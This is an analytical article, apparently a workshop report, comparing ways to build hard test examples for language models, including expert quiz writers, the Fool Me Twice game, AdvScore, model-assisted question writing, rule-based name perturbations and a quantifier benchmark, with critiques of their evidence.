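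Google DeepMind launched the exam with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If the organisers add the winning tasks to the exam, it will stay difficult for longer. But the handicap will then shift to the models contestants used to find the failures, and only scores on the old questions will be comparable with the November 2026 results.

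## Who should write the hard examples: experts, assisted annotators or rules

At the workshop, Jordan Boyd-Graber argued for getting hard examples from experienced writers with the right incentives, and Sherry Tongshuang Wu discussed models that help people write. Two papers in the proceedings relied less on human writers. One altered existing text by fixed rules, and the other used a logical theory of words such as "most" to decide what to test.

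### Quiz writers against a search engine

According to the abstract in DADC's programme, Boyd-Graber wanted incentives that would get people to use a writing tool, to write interesting questions that other people could answer, and to challenge a question-answering system. In the talk's first project, *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited people who already wrote questions for Quizbowl, a contest between school or university teams. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that begins with obscure facts and ends with an easy one, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Its writers therefore had a clear idea of what makes a question hard but fair. The researchers offered prizes for questions used in live matches between people and computers. Writers could submit a question even if they couldn't beat the system with it.

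As the writer typed, the screen showed the system's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. There were two systems, a search engine that matched words in the question against stored text and a small neural network. In one example, a writer began a question about Johannes Brahms with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system immediately answered correctly, because Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system guessed Chopin. The system later recognised the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", so the writer gave it in German. Someone who knows the music could still answer the question after both changes.

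The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. To check that these were fair, the researchers read sixty of them to experienced players, mixed with sixty ordinary questions from a high-school championship. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted the new questions earlier, with 42% of the question left instead of 28%. Computers did much worse on the new questions. The accuracy of a neural model that no writer had targeted fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the new ones. In 2017, a system from Studio Ousia had beaten a team of experts by 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions. On forty of the new ones, a comparable team beat it by 300 to 30.

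Longhorns and Fireworks had no such evidence that their questions were fair, because neither team tried them on other people.

The writers aimed 807 of the questions at the search engine and 406 at the neural network. Questions that fooled the search engine were also hard for the neural models, but the reverse was not true. This is partly because an unfamiliar clue can mislead a neural network, while a search engine largely ignores words it can't match. In a question about Tiananmen Square, the network recognised a clue about the *World Economic Herald* until the writer added a joke about the beards of communist leaders.

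Boyd-Graber argued that focusing on retrieval, the search for relevant text, brings out diverse information, spares writers frustration and uses their expertise. The point about frustration fits a case Wallace and colleagues describe, in which a writer kept changing the words the neural network had relied on, failed every time and gave up. The one-way transfer is a further reason to target a search engine, though it comes from a single experiment with models from 2018.

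### Fool Me Twice

Unlike quizbowl, fact-checking had no supply of willing writers, so the second project in the talk, *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), built a game and recruited Google employees to play it. The results are therefore better evidence about incentives than about expertise, although the talk's abstract describes both projects as work with experienced writers.

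A player receives a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim based on it and marks the evidence. Another player, the voter, later sees two claims and has to pick the false one. A voter who picks correctly right away earns 120 points. The reward shrinks as time passes and whenever the voter asks for a piece of evidence, and the points the voter loses go to the author. If the voter picks the wrong claim, neither player earns anything from that vote.

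This rule discourages unfair claims. Suppose voters always work out one claim, but only after giving up 90 points. Its author earns 90 points each time. If voters give up 110 points on another claim but half of them are misled, its author earns only 55 on average. Authors therefore do best when voters struggle but still work out the claim. In the 2022 competition, by contrast, an unanswerable question counted as a success until an expert rejected it.

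The search system also gives authors a reason to write claims that challenge computers. While writing, they see the evidence that a simple word-matching search would choose and the words that led to it. Voters' clues also come from a search, so an author who avoids those words gives voters less helpful clues and earns more points. For example, one claim said that "Prince Hal" became a top executive after retiring from baseball. The search found a passage on how Hal Newhouser got that nickname but missed the one about his banking career.

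The game produced 12,968 claims, about half of them true. A BERT classifier that saw only the claim was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% on FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset written by crowdworkers. The wording of the new claims therefore held fewer clues to whether they were true. When also given the correct evidence, BERT scored 78.1% on the new claims and 93.3% on FEVER.

The claims were hardest for word-matching search, the kind their writers had seen. It found 28.3% of the relevant evidence in its top ten results, compared with 53.2% for FEVER. A neural search system did almost as well on the new claims as on FEVER, with 51.0% against 58.7%.

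People led the models by less than in Quizbowl. Voters chose correctly 79.6% of the time, barely above BERT's score with the correct evidence. BERT scored only 64.2% when it relied on search results for evidence. The comparison with voters is rough because they worked against the clock and began with no evidence.

The game's data also contains some errors. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined fifty claims that both people and models had got wrong, and found that two had the wrong label and two more lacked necessary evidence. One of their examples of good reasoning is also doubtful. The claim is that the composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin, and the dataset labels it true because Milhaud had married a cousin. But the child of a first cousin is a first cousin once removed, so voters who called the claim false may have done so because they knew this.

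### AdvScore and how hard questions age

A model's error rate does not show whether people would have done any better. Boyd-Graber helped to develop a measure that does. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, started from item response theory, a statistical method used in educational testing. It treats people and models alike as test-takers, and uses the pattern of their answers to estimate how skilled each one is and how hard each question is:

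p(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The term γ is the question's discriminability, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. Sung and colleagues compare "Who founded Tbilisi?" with "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean either the country or the US state. Equal numbers of people might get each one right, but knowledgeable people do better on the Tbilisi question, so its γ is high. Skill hardly helps on the ambiguous question.

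The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The main part is μ, the probability that a typical above-average person answers correctly minus the same probability for an above-average model. δ measures how much the probabilities vary among the most skilled people. κ rewards discriminability and equals 1 − e^(−γ) with this formula for the probabilities. A positive score means people have the advantage.

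Suppose people have a skill of 1, models have a skill of 0, and the question has a difficulty of 0.5. If γ is 2, people have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models 27%, so μ is 0.46 and κ is 0.86. With δ at 0.1, the score is 0.78. If γ is only 0.2, the chances are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the score falls to about 0.06 even with no reduction for δ.

Sung and colleagues added δ to mark down ambiguous questions, but it seems to do nearly the opposite. Their formula calculates δ from the estimated probabilities, not from the raw answers. If skill makes no difference to a question, every expert gets about the same probability, and δ is close to zero. It is larger for questions that separate good experts from very good ones. The averages for four datasets fit this explanation, since δ is smallest where κ is smallest:

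| Dataset | AdvScore | μ | δ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| *Fool Me Twice* | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The flaw does little harm, because a low γ already pulls μ towards zero. Bamboogle is a set of general-knowledge questions that combine two facts, and models now do better on it than the people tested.

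Sung and colleagues built the AdvQA dataset with AdvScore in mind. Crowdworkers in an early trial often wrote ambiguous questions, so the researchers recruited five trivia writers. The writing tool showed them search results, the answers of small language models and the words that had most influenced those answers. The writers whose questions earned the highest AdvScores received prizes of $500, $250 and $100. Together, the five wrote 399 questions, of which 182 remained after an editor's review and complaints from the expert teams who answered them.

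Sung and colleagues describe the questions as realistic, but many are realistic only in a quiz. One asks which play is left after subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Both belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of American colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*.

To see how adversarial datasets age, the researchers recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding new models as they appeared. The *Trick Me If You Can* questions scored highest in 2020, but their score then fell sharply. *Fool Me Twice* and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score fell least and was the highest in 2024.

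This comparison does not establish that AdvQA's method produces longer-lasting questions. AdvQA's writers worked in spring 2023, so their questions were about a year old by 2024, while the Quizbowl questions were about six years old. The list of models includes only one from 2020, a search-based system, so the starting scores are also unreliable. AdvQA's human answers came partly from teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came only from crowdworkers, which probably widened the gap between the two datasets. A fairer comparison would follow each dataset for the same number of years and have the same people answer all the questions.

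The result does show that expert questions can stay hard for later models than the ones used to write them. AdvQA's writers practised against DistilBERT and T5, and people still had the advantage over models on those questions when the comparison included GPT-4 and Llama 3.

### Models that suggest questions

Wu's talk covered using models to help people write counterfactual examples, which are existing texts changed slightly to find out where a model's answer changes. According to DADC's abstract, the right kind of assistant depends on the purpose, which Wu illustrated with three tools called CheckList, Polyjuice and Tailor. Someone testing a model already has a goal, such as checking how it handles negation, and needs an assistant that follows instructions closely. People collecting training data tend to make the same few changes, so their assistant has to counteract that bias, and the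 choice of which suggestions to show becomes important.

*Models in the Loop*, the follow-up to the SynQA paper, tested a similar choice for question writing. Bartolo and colleagues gave crowdworkers a generator that suggested questions about a passage, which they could accept, edit or ignore. In some conditions, it also suggested the answer. The researchers varied the generator's training data and whether it suggested the most probable questions, the ones the opponent model answered worst, or the ones on which the opponent was least confident. They randomly assigned workers to 20 conditions and collected 2,000 checked questions in each.

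The table shows six of these conditions. In the four with suggestions, the generator was trained on AdversarialQA and workers tried to beat the opponent. The last two columns give F1 scores for an ELECTRA model trained on the questions. "Outside datasets" refers to MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets from other sources.

| Help for the worker | Seconds per question | Validated error rate | Seconds per success | Hardest part of AdversarialQA | Outside datasets |
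|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no opponent | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| None, with opponent | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Likeliest questions | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
| Questions hardest for the opponent | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Likeliest questions, with answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Hardest questions, with answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

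The paper reports a speed-up of more than 30% and a model error rate more than five times as high, but these figures come from different conditions. Workers in the condition in the last row came close to both, working 28% faster than unassisted workers and beating the model five times as often.

Suggestions helped less with the quality of the training data. They raised scores on the harder parts of AdversarialQA, by up to 6.1 points on questions written against BERT. But on the outside datasets and the easiest part of AdversarialQA, data from all 18 assisted conditions led to lower scores than data from unassisted workers who were trying to beat the model. All 18 comparisons share that one baseline, so a lucky baseline result could explain the smallest gaps. It is less likely to explain the gaps of 2.4 to 3.6 points on the outside datasets for the conditions that suggested answers. Suggestions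 would produce this pattern if they steered people towards a narrower range of questions.

A high error rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful the questions are for training. In one condition, workers were not trying to beat the opponent model, but received the suggestions it had answered worst. The model answered 4.02% of their questions incorrectly, more than twice the rate for unassisted workers who were trying to beat it. Yet a model trained on the assisted workers' questions scored 54.3 on the outside datasets, well below 58.8.

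### Rules for altering names

Rules can produce hard examples without a human writer. In *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, Das and Paik (2022) used them to test software that finds names in text and labels each as a person, a place or an organisation. They applied four automatic changes to five English datasets and ran Flair, spaCy, CoreNLP and DeepPavlov's version of BERT on the results.

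| Change to the text | Effect on the systems |
|---|---|
| Remove the capital letters | Large drops for every system. BERT coped best among those that use capitals, with Flair close behind. |
| Capitalise random words, as many as there were words in names | Large drops, slightly smaller than without capitals. Flair did best among the systems that use capitals. |
| Replace each name with a name of another type | Large drops. Flair did best on all five datasets. |
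| Move names to random places in the text | Generally smaller drops. Flair dropped most, which Das and Paik counted as the best result. |

Das and Paik concluded that the systems rely too much on capital letters and too little on context. Their evidence on capitals is convincing. People often write messages without capitals, and scanned documents often have them in the wrong places. Removing or misplacing capitals doesn't change what a name refers to, so the original labels remain correct.

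The changes to context are harder to interpret. If a rule turns "The train to London was late" into "The train to Microsoft was late", the context calls for a place. Das and Paik count a system as having failed if it relies on the name's familiar meaning, but many readers would still call Microsoft a company and find the sentence strange. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) warned that even small wording changes can create a new name or alter the type of an existing one, which makes the original labels wrong. A human check would show how often this happened, but Das and Paik presented the lack of human involvement as an advantage.

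Moving names to random positions raises a similar problem. Das and Paik reasoned that a system that uses context well should do worse when the context is meaningless. But a person would still recognise "London" as a city in a string of nonsense, so a system that still labels it as a place is not clearly making a mistake.

### Testing what "most" means

A linguistic theory can also determine in advance what a test covers. Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, studied quantifiers, words and phrases such as "all", "few" and "more than three". In logic, a quantifier states a relation between two sets. If A is the set of dogs and B is the set of things that bark, "most dogs bark" means

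|A ∩ B| > |A \ B|

or that there are more dogs that bark than dogs that do not. "More than three dogs bark" means |A ∩ B| > 3. The researchers sorted quantifiers into 11 types and searched existing datasets for them. About 10% of the hypotheses in NLI datasets contained one, and so did about 5% of the questions in two question-answering datasets.

In one passage, a man left his last statements, one in Latin and the rest in German. When asked which language most of them were in, RoBERTa selected "Latin and German".

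The models' difficulty with quantifiers barely showed in ordinary test scores. Across several NLI datasets, BERT scored 83.3% on examples with quantifiers and 84.4% on all examples, while RoBERTa scored 85.5% and 87.3%. Words for proportions, such as "most" and "few", were generally harder than counts, but some types of quantifier occurred only a few times.

Cui and colleagues therefore built a harder test, GQNLI. They wrote 100 pairs of texts and hypotheses by hand, choosing ones that a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI got wrong or classified with low confidence. They kept the vocabulary simple so that the quantifiers would be the main difficulty. One text describes six dogs, five of which are running, and the hypothesis is that one dog sits. A reader has to notice that there is a sixth dog and that it might be standing. The researchers then expanded the set to 300 examples by changing other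 words, such as replacing dogs with cats.

The best model tested, a version of DeBERTa, scored 48%, compared with 33% for guessing. The 300 examples contain only about 100 independent problems, so the margin of error is around ten points, too wide to tell the leading models apart. The RoBERTa model used to choose the examples scored 28.2%, which is below chance, as one would expect from Bowman's objection to such tests. But models that had no part in the selection also did badly, so the difficulty was not limited to RoBERTa. Two of the researchers agreed closely on the labels, which is stronger evidence of clear answers than Das and Paik had for their changes to context.

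### Choosing between them

Unassisted crowdworkers were much slower than a Fireworks member working alone, but with the best suggestions from an assistant they needed less than half that member's time per success. The advantage may be larger, because the Fireworks figure is from before an expert's check. But an assistant has to be trained on earlier data, and the best one was trained on adversarial questions that other people had already written. Experts need not be expensive if they enjoy the work. AdvQA's trivia experts received $1,100 in gift cards, or about $6 for each question kept, though this leaves out the organisers' time. Once someone has written a rule, each new example takes almost no time or money.

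Experts are the best choice for writing a test of what people can do and models cannot. *Trick Me If You Can* and AdvQA both had people answer the questions, and their writers used many kinds of difficulty. Of 100 Quizbowl questions the researchers examined, 38 used paraphrase, 26 used new clues and 25 required several steps of reasoning, with some questions counted more than once. A rule produces only one kind of difficulty, so it is better for checking a particular weakness.

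Expert questions are not always the most natural, however. Hardly anyone outside a quiz would ask about Barnard and Smith. People omit capital letters every day, so a simple rule that removes them can produce realistic examples, as long as it doesn't change the correct answer.

For training data, assisted crowdworkers can write the most model-fooling questions for a given amount of work, but these questions depend heavily on particular models. In the conditions with the highest error rates, the model that annotators were trying to fool was used both to select their suggestions and to test their questions. Bartolo and colleagues also used an ELECTRA model both as this opponent and to measure the value of the data, so the gains might be smaller for an unrelated model. Projects whose models need to work on unfamiliar text should collect some adversarial questions without suggestions.

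Researchers can also combine the methods. Cui and colleagues used theory to choose the problem, had people write the examples and substituted words to produce more of them. In one example, two thirds of a group of children wear red tops and the rest wear green. A version of DeBERTa correctly classified this as contradicting the claim that 80% to 90% of them do not wear red, but got the same problem wrong when the researchers changed red to beige and green to cyan.
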